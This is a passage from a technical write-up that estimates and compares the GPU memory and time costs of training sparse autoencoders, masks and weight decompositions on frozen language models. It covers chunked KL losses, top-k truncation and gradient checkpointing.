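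- **Attention without FlashAttention.** The attention weights for one text of 8,192 tokens take 4.3 GB per layer in 16-bit precision, or 69 GB for sixteen layers. Code that computes the softmax in 32 bits and then converts the result can keep both versions, which takes 12.9 GB per layer.

The memory needed for the attention weights depends on how the tokens are divided into texts. Four texts of 2,048 tokens need a quarter as much as one text of 8,192, because tokens in different texts don't attend to each other. The sizes of the other tensors depend only on the total number of tokens. A researcher can check an estimate by comparing the memory allocated before and after one later layer's forward pass.

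### The output head

The output head consists of the final normalization and the matrix that produces the vocabulary scores, called logits. Like the other frozen linear maps, this matrix doesn't need its input for the backward pass, but its output is very large. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so one set of logits in 32-bit precision takes

$$8{,}192 \times 128{,}256 \times 4 \text{ bytes} = 4.2 \text{ GB},$$

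as much as the stored activations of four layers. A KL loss compares two such sets, one from the original run and one from the run with the SAE, which makes 8.4 GB.

An ordinary implementation uses considerably more. The same kind of loss appears in knowledge distillation, which trains one model, the student, to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. For an SAE, the original run acts as the teacher and the altered run as the student. Tu and Dong (2026), in *DisaggKD*, listed what a standard KL loss in NVIDIA's distillation software holds at its peak, in units of one 32-bit logit tensor:

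| Contents | Units |
|---|---|
| Both sets of 16-bit logits | 1 |
| Their 32-bit copies | 2 |
| Exponentials of the student's logits | 1 |
| Log-probabilities of teacher and student | 2 |
| KL terms before summation | 1 |
| Buffer for averaging the loss across devices | 1 |
| Gradient of the student's logits, in 32 and 16 bits | 1.5 |

They fitted the count partly to the points at which training ran out of memory. On a single device, where nothing needs averaging, the total is 8.5 units. In the Llama example that would be 36 GB, more than twice the activations of all sixteen layers. The two amounts must be added together because every downstream layer's activations are in memory when the model reaches the loss.

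### Computing the loss in pieces

The KL loss is a sum over tokens, so the computer can process a few hundred tokens at a time and discard their logits before going on. For one token, let $z$ be the original logits and $\hat z$ the altered ones. The loss $\mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y)$ equals

$$\sum_v \hat y_v (\hat z_v - z_v) \;-\; \log \sum_v e^{\hat z_v} \;+\; \log \sum_v e^{z_v} .$$

Each part is a sum over the vocabulary, so the computer can split the vocabulary too. A kernel reads the logits in blocks and keeps running totals. To avoid overflow, it subtracts the largest logit so far before taking exponentials, and it rescales the earlier totals when it finds a larger one. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) describes such a kernel that also computes the logits one block at a time. Tu and Dong process tokens in blocks and keep running totals over the vocabulary, and they prove that their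 loss and its gradient equal the usual ones in exact arithmetic.

The backward pass needs the gradient for each altered logit, which is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y)}{\partial \hat z_v} = \hat y_v \left( \log \frac{\hat y_v}{y_v} - \mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y) \right).$$

The computer recomputes a chunk's logits, forms this gradient, multiplies it by the transposed output matrix, and keeps only the gradient for the final 4,096-number vector. In 16-bit precision, these gradients take 67 MB for all 8,192 tokens. One logit tensor for a 512-token chunk takes 0.26 GB, and 8.5 of them take 2.2 GB.

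Chunking only the loss saves less memory than also chunking the multiplication by the output matrix. In *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs*, Ryskulov, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained a 3.2-billion-parameter student from Llama 3.1 8B on texts of 8,192 tokens. With the teacher's probabilities computed in advance, peak memory was 78 GB for an ordinary loss. It fell to 62 GB when they chunked the loss but kept the full set of student logits, and to 58 GB when they chunked the multiplication as well. The training loss followed the same curve each time. These totals include a trainable student and its optimizer, so only the 20 GB difference is relevant to an SAE. That difference equals almost five logit tensors of 4.2 GB each. Tu and Dong measured a similar reduction of 5.1 logit-sized tensors from their fused loss. Both figures are below the full count of logit-sized tensors,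 probably because memory peaks at another point in the step once the loss calculation uses little of it.

Ryskulov and colleagues also tested the output head alone, split across two GPUs, with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 131,072. At 32,768 tokens, memory per GPU was 85.2 GiB for the ordinary loss, 17.7 GiB with full student logits and a chunked loss, and 5.45 GiB with everything chunked. Recomputing the logits made the fully chunked version about 8% slower than the one with full student logits at this length, but it was faster from 65,536 tokens on. Recomputation has a smaller effect on a whole training step. In the Llama example, the output matrix holds 0.53 billion of the 8 billion weights, so multiplying by it once more adds roughly 3% to the step's matrix multiplications.

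An exact chunked loss leaves fidelity unchanged apart from rounding, so it seems a sensible default for any SAE trained on an output loss. *Distillation with Errors* (Zhang and Li, 2026) proposes a method called *DWE* to speed up the backward pass through the output head. DWE replaces each token's full logit gradient with a random one that has at most 16 nonzero entries and equals the full gradient on average. This shortened the paper's training runs by 10–16%, but the sampling starts from the full gradient over the vocabulary, so it doesn't by itself avoid the large tensors. Part of the speedup comes from computing the output matrix's own gradient faster, and a frozen model never computes that gradient.

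### Keeping only the most likely tokens

Another way to save memory is to keep only the $k$ most likely tokens from the original run. Memory grows in proportion to $k$, while the probability covered soon levels off. Ryskulov and colleagues stored the teacher's top 100 probabilities per token and reached almost the same training loss as with the full distribution. Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, found that the top 16 tokens covered most of the probability and that storing them took 144 MiB per batch.

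These methods use the KL divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(y, \hat y)$, which weights each token by its original probability, so tokens outside the top $k$ drop out of the sum. $\mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y)$ weights each token by its altered probability, so computing it requires $\log y_v$ for every token the altered model gives weight to, including those whose original probability is missing. Using top-$k$ probabilities for an end-to-end SAE may therefore mean changing the direction of the loss as well as truncating it.

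Truncation also changes which outputs minimize the loss. Ryskulov and colleagues leave the kept probabilities unscaled, so they sum to $M$, slightly below 1, and normalize the student over the whole vocabulary. The gradient for each logit is $M\hat y_v - y_v$ for a kept token and $M\hat y_v$ for any other. Even if the SAE reproduced the original model exactly, this gradient would push the other tokens toward zero probability, though only weakly when $M$ is close to 1. Rescaling both distributions so that the kept tokens sum to 1 would give a perfect SAE zero loss, but it would also give zero loss to any SAE that gets the kept tokens' relative probabilities right and the rest of the vocabulary wrong.

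In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) tested the rescaled version in an interpretability setting. They trained lenses, which are small maps that predict the model's final output from an intermediate activation. A lens skips the layers between that activation and the frozen output head, so most of the activation memory comes from the logits. On GPT-2 small, they compared the full loss with two losses that score only 512 vocabulary tokens at each position. One uses the 512 most likely tokens, and the other uses the 256 most likely plus a random sample of 256 from the rest, with the sample weighted so that the gradient is correct on average.

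| Loss | Peak memory (GB) | KL at the last layer | Mean KL over 12 layers | Thousand text tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full vocabulary | 16.3 | 0.043 | 0.600 | 60.8 |
| Top 512 | 4.8 | 0.050 | 0.903 | 54.6 |
| Top 256 and 256 sampled | 8.2 | 0.067 | 0.637 | 50.9 |

Keeping only the top 512 worked well near the output but gave much worse lenses in the early layers. An SAE's altered predictions are usually closer to the original ones than an early lens's are, so truncation would probably do less harm with an SAE. Neither version saved time at this setting, although keeping only the top 256 raised the speed to 96,500 tokens per second.

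The saving can vanish if the software collects the needed rows of the output matrix for every position into one tensor. Pettyjohn and colleagues calculate that this tensor would take 68.7 GB for 8,192 positions, 512 selected tokens and a width of 4,096, far more than the full logits take. Their fused kernel needs 0.15 GB. On LLaMA-3-8B with a 40 GB GPU, computing the full loss ran out of memory for texts longer than about 2,000 tokens, while both subset losses still worked at about 4,000.

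The loss can also be computed at fewer positions. Jin and colleagues apply one KL term only where the teacher is uncertain, which reduced that term's extra memory from 1,617.5 to 219.3 MB on average. For an SAE, choosing positions at random would keep the gradient correct on average but make it noisier. It would save hardly any memory in the downstream layers, because later tokens can attend to the positions that the loss skips.

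### Keeping the final vector instead of the logits

Instead of storing the original run's logits, the software can save each token's final vector and use the frozen output head to recompute the logits in chunks when computing the loss. For Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors for 8,192 tokens take 67 MB in 16-bit precision, while the logits would take 31 times as much. Unlike truncation, this method keeps the whole distribution.

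Distillation systems use the same method to send targets between devices. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that sends the teacher's final vectors, rebuilds the logits where the student trains, and computes $\mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y)$ in blocks. According to this report, DeepSeek-V4 also sends vectors instead of logits. The saving depends on the ratio of vocabulary size to model width. Tu and Dong give factors from 8, for a teacher with 405 billion parameters, to 121, for a much narrower one. The rebuilding step has to repeat everything the teacher does after the saved vector, including the final normalization and any cap on the logits.

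*Building Telecom Language Models with RSOD* (Nagesh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) checked the accuracy of rebuilt logits on a Llama-3.1-8B teacher. Over 50 positions, the most likely token always matched the teacher's own output. The average error in a logit was 0.000007, and the largest was 0.06.

A researcher who trains several SAEs on the same text can also save the targets to disk. For 100 million tokens, full 16-bit logits would take 25.7 TB, final vectors 0.82 TB, and the top 100 probabilities with their token IDs about 60 GB. In distillation, computing targets in advance also frees the memory that held the teacher, which was a large part of the drop from 103 to 78 GB that Ryskulov and colleagues measured. End-to-end SAE training saves less memory because the altered run uses the same frozen weights as the original. But it can skip the original run's pass through the downstream layers,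 which is roughly a fifth to a quarter of the matrix multiplications in a training step.

### The whole budget and how it grows

The SAE adds its own weights and optimizer state. Suppose it has 65,536 features, sixteen times the width of the residual stream. Its encoder and decoder then have 537 million weights. The common Adam optimizer keeps two running averages for each weight, so with the weight and its gradient there are four numbers, or 16 bytes in 32-bit precision. The complete budget for the Llama example is:

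| Item | GB |
|---|---|
| Frozen model weights | 16.1 |
| Saved activations of 16 downstream layers | 16.1 |
| SAE weights, gradients and optimizer state | 8.6 |
| One tensor of SAE features, stored densely in 16 bits | 1.1 |
| Ordinary KL loss (8.5 logit tensors) | 35.7 |
| **Total** | **77.6** |

This would barely fit on an 80 GB GPU, if at all, because the GPU's software and temporary buffers also take up memory. Computing the loss in chunks of 512 tokens shrinks the last item to about 2 GB and the total to about 44 GB. The downstream activations then take almost twice as much memory as everything the optimizer needs for the SAE.

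For other models of the Llama type, let $N$ be the number of tokens, $f$ the width of the MLP and $h_{kv}$ the combined width of the key heads. An SAE after layer $l$ of $L$ needs approximately

$$M = 2N\,(L - l)\,(4h + 2h_{kv} + 3f) \text{ bytes}$$

for the downstream layers. Doubling the number of tokens or the number of downstream layers doubles this amount. For Llama-3.1-8B it gives:

| Tokens | SAE after layer 8 | SAE after layer 16 | SAE after layer 24 | One 32-bit logit tensor |
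|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 6.0 GB | 4.0 GB | 2.0 GB | 1.1 GB |
| 8,192 | 24.2 GB | 16.1 GB | 8.1 GB | 4.2 GB |
| 32,768 | 96.7 GB | 64.5 GB | 32.2 GB | 16.8 GB |

The memory for logits grows with the number of tokens but not with the number of downstream layers. For an SAE near the output, an ordinary KL loss can therefore take several times as much memory as the layers after the SAE. The memory for the SAE's weights and optimizer state doesn't depend on the number of tokens or downstream layers, so it takes up the largest share of the total when batches are small.

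Doubling every width in a layer doubles the size of its activations but quadruples the size of its weight matrices. The 70-billion-parameter model in the same family has 80 layers, with a residual stream width of 8,192 and an MLP width of 28,672. Each layer stores about 0.24 MB per token, twice as much as in the 8B model. Training an SAE in the middle of the 70B model with 8,192 tokens would take 79 GB for the activations of the 40 downstream layers, compared with 141 GB for the model's weights, which alone are too large for one 80 GB GPU. In the 8B model, activations and weights take equal amounts of memory at that number of tokens.

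## Methods that intervene at many layers at once

Many methods train components at several depths in the same run. Backpropagation then stores activations from the earliest component onward, and each later component on the path adds only what it stores itself.

Suppose a researcher jointly trains SAEs after layers 8, 16 and 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, on 8,192 tokens at a time. The 24 layers after the first SAE store 24.2 GB, the same as if that SAE were trained alone. Each further SAE adds about 8.6 GB for its weights, gradients and optimizer state, plus its own activations. Joint training takes less time than three separate runs, because the gradient passes through 24 layers per step instead of 24 + 16 + 8 = 48 over the three runs.

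Some methods add much more memory than this, because their components store large tensors of their own or because they change how the model computes.

### Masks on activations

A mask multiplies an activation by trainable numbers between 0 and 1. As with IA3's scaling factors, the computer has to keep that activation in memory to compute the mask's gradient, even where a frozen layer alone would not require it.

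*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes masks in every layer after each normalization, on the queries, keys and values, after the MLP's activation function, and on the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks. In the GPT-style layer counted earlier, with width $h$ and 16-bit numbers, those masks would add $4h$, $6h$, $8h$ and $4h$ bytes per token, respectively. With FlashAttention and no dropout, a frozen layer needs $20h$ bytes, so the masks bring it to $42h$. A layer with trainable weights and no masks needs $32h$, so masking a frozen model this densely can take more activation memory than fine-tuning all of it.

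*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) trains masks for units ranging from single neurons to whole blocks. A mask for a whole block can be a single number, but its gradient still depends on the block's entire output, so using fewer masks doesn't necessarily save memory.

### A mask on every connection

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, mask the connections between parts of the model instead of the parts themselves. An attention head's output might matter to only one later head, and a mask on the head itself can't keep that connection while removing the others.

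Edge Pruning therefore can't use a single shared residual stream. It needs a different sum for each receiving part, so it keeps a list of all earlier outputs instead. If $y_j$ is the output of part $j$, the input to part $i$ is

$$v_i = \sum_{j<i} \big( z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde y_j \big) .$$

The mask $z_{ji}$ belongs to the connection from $j$ to $i$. The vector $\tilde y_j$ is part $j$'s output on a corrupted text, which has a small change that alters the right answer, such as a different name. A mask of 1 keeps the connection, and a mask of 0 replaces the information it carries with that from the corrupted text. Training minimizes the KL divergence from the original model's output while pushing the masks toward zero, and afterwards each mask becomes exactly 0 or 1.

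The backward pass uses

$$\bar z_{ji} = (y_j - \tilde y_j) \cdot \bar v_i, \qquad \bar y_j = \sum_{i>j} z_{ji}\, \bar v_i ,$$

with the first product summed over tokens. Every earlier output therefore has to stay in memory, in both its clean and its corrupted version. An ordinary model doesn't need the heads' outputs separately at full width, because it adds them together straight away.

The number of inputs also grows, because each head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values. Each input goes through its own normalization, which has to store it. The table gives the number of these vectors per token for GPT-2 small (12 layers of 12 heads) and Meta's CodeLlama-13B (40 layers of 40 heads).

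| Vectors of full width per token | GPT-2 small | CodeLlama-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to blocks and output head, ordinary model | 25 | 81 |
| Separate inputs with Edge Pruning | 445 | 4,841 |
| Outputs in the complete list | 157 | 1,641 |
| Outputs held if each block gets a new copy of the list | 2,041 | 67,281 |

The last row depends on the software. Joining tensors in PyTorch creates a new tensor, so a program that extends the list before each block and saves every version stores the earliest outputs dozens of times. For CodeLlama-13B, with a width of 5,120 and 16-bit numbers, the copies would take 0.69 GB per token, or 50 GB for a text of 72 tokens. The frozen model's ordinary activations would take about 0.4 GB for the same text. Computing the gradient doesn't require the copies, since the final list contains all the earlier ones.

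Bhaskar and colleagues confirm that joining the outputs raises memory use. Their GPT-2 runs fitted on one 80 GB GPU, with 32 texts of 64 tokens per step, and took about 45 minutes. Each CodeLlama-13B run used 32 H100 GPUs and 600 GB of CPU memory for around 35 hours, although the model's 16-bit weights take only 26 GB. The batch size was 1 and the texts had at most 72 tokens, even though the run saved memory by recomputing activations and splitting the weights across the GPUs. The number of GPUs is a loose measure of memory use because extra GPUs also shorten a run, but such short texts suggest that memory was the limit.

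Edge Pruning uses this memory to run faster and find more accurate circuits than ACDC, an earlier method that tests connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output. In one comparison, GPT-2 had to name the person who receives an object. With 200 examples and 96.6% of connections removed, ACDC took 18,783 seconds and Edge Pruning took 2,756. The KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's was 0.92 for ACDC and 0.25 for Edge Pruning.

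### Dropping connections from earlier blocks

DiscoGP, a related method from 2025, trains masks on individual weights as well as on connections. It replaces a removed connection with zero, so it doesn't need the corrupted outputs. But it has a loss term that pushes the model without the circuit toward random guessing, which takes a second masked pass to compute.

Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) applied DiscoGP to speech models in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*. With connection masks enabled, neither the speech model HuBERT nor Llama-3.2-1B fitted in the memory of a 24 GB GPU, and models that did fit sometimes allowed only one or two examples per batch.

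They trace the cost to the number of connections. With $B$ blocks of $H$ heads, each of the $3H$ attention inputs in a block can receive any earlier output, which gives roughly

$$\tfrac{3}{2} H^2 B^2$$

masks. Their remedy keeps only the connections into queries, keys and values that come from the current and previous block, and sets older contributions to zero. The MLPs keep all their connections. The leading terms are then

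$$6 H^2 B + \tfrac{1}{2} H B^2 .$$

Wei and colleagues call this a reduction from quartic to cubic growth, counting the powers of $H$ and $B$ together, but both expressions still grow quadratically with depth, $B$. By their formulas, the number of masks for GPT-2 small falls from 32,491 to 12,403, a factor of 2.6. For a model with CodeLlama-13B's 40 blocks of 40 heads, it would fall by a factor of 9.

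The masks take up only 0.13 MB for GPT-2 small in 32-bit precision. The number of masks indicates memory use only to the extent that the software holds a tensor for each connection. The evidence that the reduced method saves memory in practice is that it ran entirely on 48 GB GPUs, while the original needed a mixture of 48 GB and 80 GB GPUs.

The next table gives the circuits' test accuracy on five tasks, in percent, with HuBERT before the slash and Wav2Vec 2.0, a second speech model, after it. The column headings show how the paper expects memory to grow.

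| Task | All connections, $H^2B^2$ | Queries and keys cut, about a third | Queries, keys and values cut, $H^2B + HB^2$ | MLPs cut as well, $HB$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vowels | 89.2 / 85.6 | 84.4 / 88.8 | 84.5 / 90.0 | 42.2 / 53.9 |
| Consonants | 79.4 / 81.2 | 75.1 / 82.5 | 71.3 / 83.6 | 8.3 / 35.7 |
| Keywords | 91.4 / 94.1 | 90.5 / 93.7 | 91.1 / 93.6 | 70.1 / 73.4 |
| Emotions | 63.5 / 64.0 | 60.8 / 64.5 | 60.7 / 64.8 | 59.0 / 59.9 |
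| Fake speech | 96.0 / 88.7 | 96.0 / 90.0 | 95.8 / 95.0 | 89.7 / 92.0 |

Cutting the older connections into attention mostly preserves accuracy, though HuBERT loses 8 points on consonants. Cutting those into the MLPs as well ruins accuracy on several tasks. According to the paper, the reduced version leaves the discovered circuits unchanged, but the accuracies differ, and the reduced version can't find a connection into attention that skips several blocks. Adding the older outputs together under one shared mask, instead of deleting them, might do less damage. It would need almost as few masks and would keep the information available.

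Accuracy is also a weak test here of whether a circuit matches the original computation. The frozen Wav2Vec model, with no masks and a classifier trained on its output, identified 48.1% of consonants correctly, while its circuit identified 81.2%. The model evidently learned part of the task through mask training.

Comparing the circuits directly is also difficult. In Bhaskar and colleagues' GPT-2 runs, circuits from different random starts usually shared 50–70% of their combined connections. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) penalized overlap with a circuit they had already found. The second circuit also scored 100% on the name task but shared only 4.1% of the combined connections with the first. If a method that uses less memory finds a different circuit, the difference may therefore be no larger than that between two runs of the method that uses more.

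### Decomposing every weight matrix

Weight decomposition puts trained components inside the model's matrices. An early version trained components that were each as large as the whole model, so a hundred components took the memory of a hundred models. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) made the pieces much smaller. Their method, SPD, writes each matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, each the product of a column and a row:

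$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top, \qquad W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top, \qquad m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c .$$

For a matrix of 768 by 3,072, storing a piece takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. A small trained network predicts each piece's importance $g_c$ on the current input, from 0 to 1. $r_c$ is a random number in the same range. An important piece stays at full strength, while an unimportant one can be scaled to anywhere between zero and full strength. A penalty keeps the importances low.

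SPD has two output losses. The first masks all $n$ matrices together, and the second masks one at a time:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{all}} = D\big(f(x; W'^1, \dots, W'^n),\, f(x; W^1, \dots, W^n)\big),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{layerwise}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{l=1}^{n} D\big(f(x; W^1, \dots, W'^l, \dots, W^n),\, f(x; W^1, \dots, W^n)\big) .$$

$D$ is the KL divergence for language models. Despite its name, the "layerwise" loss compares the model's final outputs, so it isn't local, and the gradient still passes through everything after the masked matrix. It is meant to give a less noisy signal than masking everything at once. It needs $n$ extra masked passes per step, which was practical for SPD's toy models. The deepest had three layers with 51 neurons in total, and trained for 200,000 steps.

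*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Its method, VPD, splits the model's 24 matrices into 38,912 pieces. One pass per matrix would have taken a lot of compute, so VPD replaces both SPD losses with a single pass that masks a random subset of the matrices at each token.

VPD also adds an adversary, which sets the values $r_c$ to make the output as wrong as possible. Each training step updates these values three times. The first two updates take a forward and backward pass each, and the third uses the pass that also trains the pieces. In total, a step has four masked forward and backward passes, compared with 25 if SPD's losses had been applied to the same model. Bushnaq and colleagues found that without the adversary, badly chosen masks could make the output worse than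 random. After training with the adversary, the KL divergence was 0.83 when a fresh adversary had 20 updates, but 25.3 when it had 160. They expect deeper models to need more updates per step, which would add running time.

The run took 400,000 steps, each with 64 texts of 512 tokens. The published settings imply the following memory use if all numbers are stored in 32-bit precision. Splitting the batch across GPUs would divide the memory in the last three rows among them.

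| Item | GB |
|---|---|
| Weights of the frozen model | 0.3 |
| Pieces and importance network, with gradients and optimizer state | 10.6 |
| Adversary's values, with gradients and optimizer state | 20.4 |
| One tensor with a number for every piece and token | 5.1 |
| One set of logits | 6.6 |

The frozen model is the smallest of the components held in memory. The importance network has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the frozen model. The adversary is larger still because it keeps a separate value for every piece at every position in the batch, 1.3 billion in all, from one step to the next. Each masked matrix also has to store at least one number per piece and token for the backward pass, so memory holds several tensors of 5.1 GB.

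### Running the masked passes together or in turn

A step with several masked passes can use very different amounts of memory depending on when the backward passes run. Let pass $k$ have loss $\mathcal{L}_k$ and stored activations of size $A_k$, and let $C$ be everything that stays in memory throughout. A program can add up the losses and run one backward pass at the end, or run a backward pass after each forward pass and add up the gradients:

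$$M_{\text{together}} = C + \sum_k A_k, \qquad M_{\text{in turn}} = C + \max_k A_k .$$

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so both orders give the same update apart from rounding. They also take the same number of passes. Running the passes together can be faster only when each one is too small to keep the GPU busy.

For SPD's layerwise loss the difference grows with depth. Suppose a model has four layers with six matrices each, a frozen layer stores $s$, and masking all 24 matrices adds $E$. The pass that masks everything stores $4s + E$. A pass that masks one matrix in the first layer stores up to $4s$ plus that matrix's share of $E$, and one in the last layer stores up to $s$ plus its share. The 24 single-matrix passes add up to

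$$6\,(4 + 3 + 2 + 1)\,s + E = 60s + E .$$

Running the 25 passes one at a time instead of together reduces peak memory from as much as $64s + 2E$ to $4s + E$, a factor of between 2 and 16.

This count assumes that the unmasked matrices are the frozen originals, as in the formula for the layerwise loss. SPD's pseudocode instead rebuilds them from all their pieces at full strength. Because those pieces are trainable, every path would then start at the first layer, and the passes together would take even more memory.

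The importance network complicates the second order because all the masked passes depend on its output. PyTorch normally frees stored activations after a backward pass, so the second masked pass couldn't backpropagate through the network. One exact solution is to detach the importances, add up their gradients from each masked pass, and then run a single backward pass through the network. The network's activations count toward $C$ because they must stay in memory until that final pass. VPD's two preparatory adversary updates must run one after the other anyway, since each starts from the previous one's result, so they add time but needn't raise peak memory.

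Training the components in separate runs, however, changes the training loss. Bushnaq and colleagues compared joint and separate training using transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. They trained transcoders for all four MLPs on the output KL, either jointly or one at a time with the rest of the model intact. The separately trained transcoders raised the model's prediction loss by about 0.13–0.19 when inserted one at a time, but by 0.56–0.99 when all four were inserted together. The best jointly trained set raised it by 0.32.

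The joint set had partly learned to compensate for its own errors. When each transcoder received the original model's activations instead of the altered ones, the increase grew to 1.6–2.2. With VPD's pieces, the increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 whether the inputs were original or altered, and whether one MLP or all four were replaced.

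## Gradient checkpointing and smaller batches

Gradient checkpointing reduces peak memory by recomputing the downstream layers' activations instead of storing them. Splitting the batch reduces it by sending less text through the model at once. Both methods can preserve the gradient, so the trained component can be the same apart from rounding. But both rely on assumptions that interpretability code breaks more often than ordinary training code does.

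### Recomputing one layer at a time

For an SAE after layer $l$, a training step with per-layer checkpointing works like this:

1. The layers up to $l$ run in no-grad mode, and the SAE runs normally.
2. The downstream layers run in order. The computer keeps each layer's input and discards the layer's other activations.
3. The loss gives the gradient for the final residual stream.
4. The computer takes the last layer, runs it again from its stored input, and this time keeps everything its backward step needs. It computes the VJP, discards the layer's activations, and moves down to the layer below.
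5. When the gradient reaches the SAE, the backward pass continues through it as usual.

Let $c$ be the size of one layer's input and $S_i$ the storage that layer $i$ needs when the gradient passes through it. Checkpointing changes the peak storage for the downstream layers from

$$\sum_{i=l+1}^{L} S_i \qquad \text{to} \qquad (L-l)\,c + \max_i S_i .$$

In the Llama-3.1-8B example, with an SAE after layer 16 and 8,192 tokens, one layer's input takes 67 MB. The sixteen inputs take 1.1 GB, and the activations of the layer being recomputed take another 1 GB, so checkpointing reduces the total from 16.1 GB to about 2.1 GB. With a chunked loss, the whole training step then needs roughly 30 GB instead of 44 GB, and the model's weights take up more than half of the 30 GB.

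Checkpointing saves this much because a Llama layer's input is only a fifteenth the size of what the layer stores. Edge Pruning is an exception because each block's input is the whole list of earlier outputs. If the software copies that list for every block, checkpointing keeps all the copies. This may be one reason the CodeLlama-13B run needed so many GPUs even though it recomputed activations.

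Checkpointing the layers also doesn't reduce the memory used by the logits. NVIDIA's *Gradient (Activation) Checkpointing in NeMo-AutoModel* reports peak memory for training Llama-3.2-1B on eight texts of 2,048 tokens per GPU, with each change apparently added to the previous ones. The peak was 53.0 GB at first, 47.6 GB after splitting the model across eight GPUs, 33.1 GB after adding checkpointing, and 7.3 GB after switching to a more memory-efficient loss calculation at the output layer.

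### Longer segments and the square-root scheme

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost*, adapted checkpointing from older work on automatic differentiation and showed how to apply it to neural networks in general. They divide a network of $n$ layers into $k$ equal segments and keep only the values at the boundaries. The backward pass recomputes one segment at a time. If each layer stores one unit and each boundary also takes one unit, the total is

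$$\frac{n}{k} + k ,$$

which is smallest at $k = \sqrt n$, where it equals $2\sqrt n$. A network of 100 layers then needs 20 units instead of 100. Every layer still runs only one extra time. With a version of this scheme, Chen and colleagues reduced the memory for a 1,000-layer image network from 48 GB to 7 GB. Because real layers differ in size, their software adds layers to a segment until it exceeds a memory budget, and then tries several budgets to find the best plan.

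Transformers don't fit the square-root formula well, because a boundary takes much less memory than a layer. With $m$ layers per segment, the storage and the best segment length are

$$M(m) = \frac{n}{m}\,c + m\,S, \qquad m^* = \sqrt{\frac{n\,c}{S}} .$$

For the sixteen downstream layers of Llama-3.1-8B, $m^*$ is 1.03, so per-layer checkpointing is the best choice. The four-layer segments suggested by the square-root rule would take 4.3 GB instead of 2.1 GB. In the 70-billion-parameter model, with 40 downstream layers and the same number of tokens, $m^*$ is 1.6. Checkpointing each layer takes 7.4 GB and checkpointing pairs of layers takes 6.6 GB, compared with 79 GB for storing everything.

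Chen and colleagues also describe a recursive version, which applies the same scheme inside each segment. Its memory use is proportional to $\log n$, but its forward computation is proportional to $n \log n$. In the Llama example, the single layer being recomputed takes half of the 2.1 GB, and recursion over layers can't reduce that half.

### The time penalty for frozen layers

Recomputation adds proportionally more time to a frozen layer than to a trainable one. If the matrix multiplications in a layer's forward pass count as one unit, a trainable layer's backward pass takes about two units, so recomputation raises the total from about three units to four, an increase of a third. A frozen layer's backward pass takes only about one unit, so recomputation raises the total from about two units to three, an increase of half.

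The increase for the whole training step is smaller because checkpointing doesn't repeat all of it. Let $d$ be the fraction of the model's layers that come after the SAE. In units of one forward pass through the whole model, the upstream layers cost $1-d$. The original run through the downstream layers, the run with the SAE, and the backward pass cost $d$ each. The total is $1 + 2d$, and recomputation increases it by

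$$\frac{d}{1 + 2d} .$$

Gradient checkpointing lengthens the training step by 25% for an SAE in the middle of the model. The increase is 17% if a quarter of the layers come after the SAE and 30% if three quarters do. If the researcher has saved the original run's targets to disk, the increase for the middle position is 33%, because the step without checkpointing is shorter.

These percentages come from counting multiplications, not from timing, and they leave out the SAE and the output head. Including both lowers the 25% to about 20% for Llama-3.1-8B with a 65,536-feature SAE.

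The available measurements are for models with trainable layers, where the calculated overhead of recomputation is 33%. Chen and colleagues measured about 30%, and Korthikanti and colleagues saw 30–40% in their training runs. In one layer of the latter group's 22-billion-parameter model, the forward pass took 7.7 milliseconds and the backward pass 11.9. Recomputation raised the backward pass to 19.5 milliseconds, increasing the layer's total time by 39%. They attribute the excess over 33% to overlapping communication between GPUs with the computation of weight gradients, which makes their backward pass shorter than two forward passes.

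NVIDIA puts the overhead at only 5–10% for transformers. This is too low for a training step spent mostly on computation in the layers, so the GPUs may have spent much of the time on other work or waiting for each other.

In Bhatia and Dangel's timings of Llama 3 8B, freezing the weights saved about 19% of the time instead of a third. If the forward pass took a third of the original time, repeating it would add roughly 41% to the frozen version's time instead of 50%.

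Software can also skip part of the recomputation. The non-reentrant version of checkpointing, which PyTorch's *torch.utils.checkpoint* (2025) recommends, stops as soon as it has recomputed every tensor that the backward pass needs. The backward pass through a Llama layer doesn't need the output of the MLP's last matrix. That matrix accounts for 27% of the layer's multiplications by weights, so stopping before it would reduce the 25% increase to about 18%.

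### Recomputing less than everything

A researcher with some memory to spare can checkpoint only some of the layers. The last layers are the best ones to store in full, because the backward pass uses and releases their activations first. In the Llama example, storing all activations for the last eight layers and only the inputs for the first eight takes 8.6 GB at the peak and halves the recomputation. The backward pass releases the later layers' 8 GB before it starts recomputing the earlier ones.

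Another option is to recompute only the parts of each layer that use a lot of memory but little computation. Chen and colleagues suggested this for image networks, keeping the results of convolutions and recomputing the normalizations and activation functions, which take less computation. For transformers, Korthikanti and colleagues recompute the attention weights, the softmax and the product with the values. In GPT-3, this removes 70% of the stored activations and adds 2.7% to the number of operations. In a 22-billion-parameter model, it lengthened a layer's forward and backward pass by 7%, compared with 39% for recomputing the whole layer.

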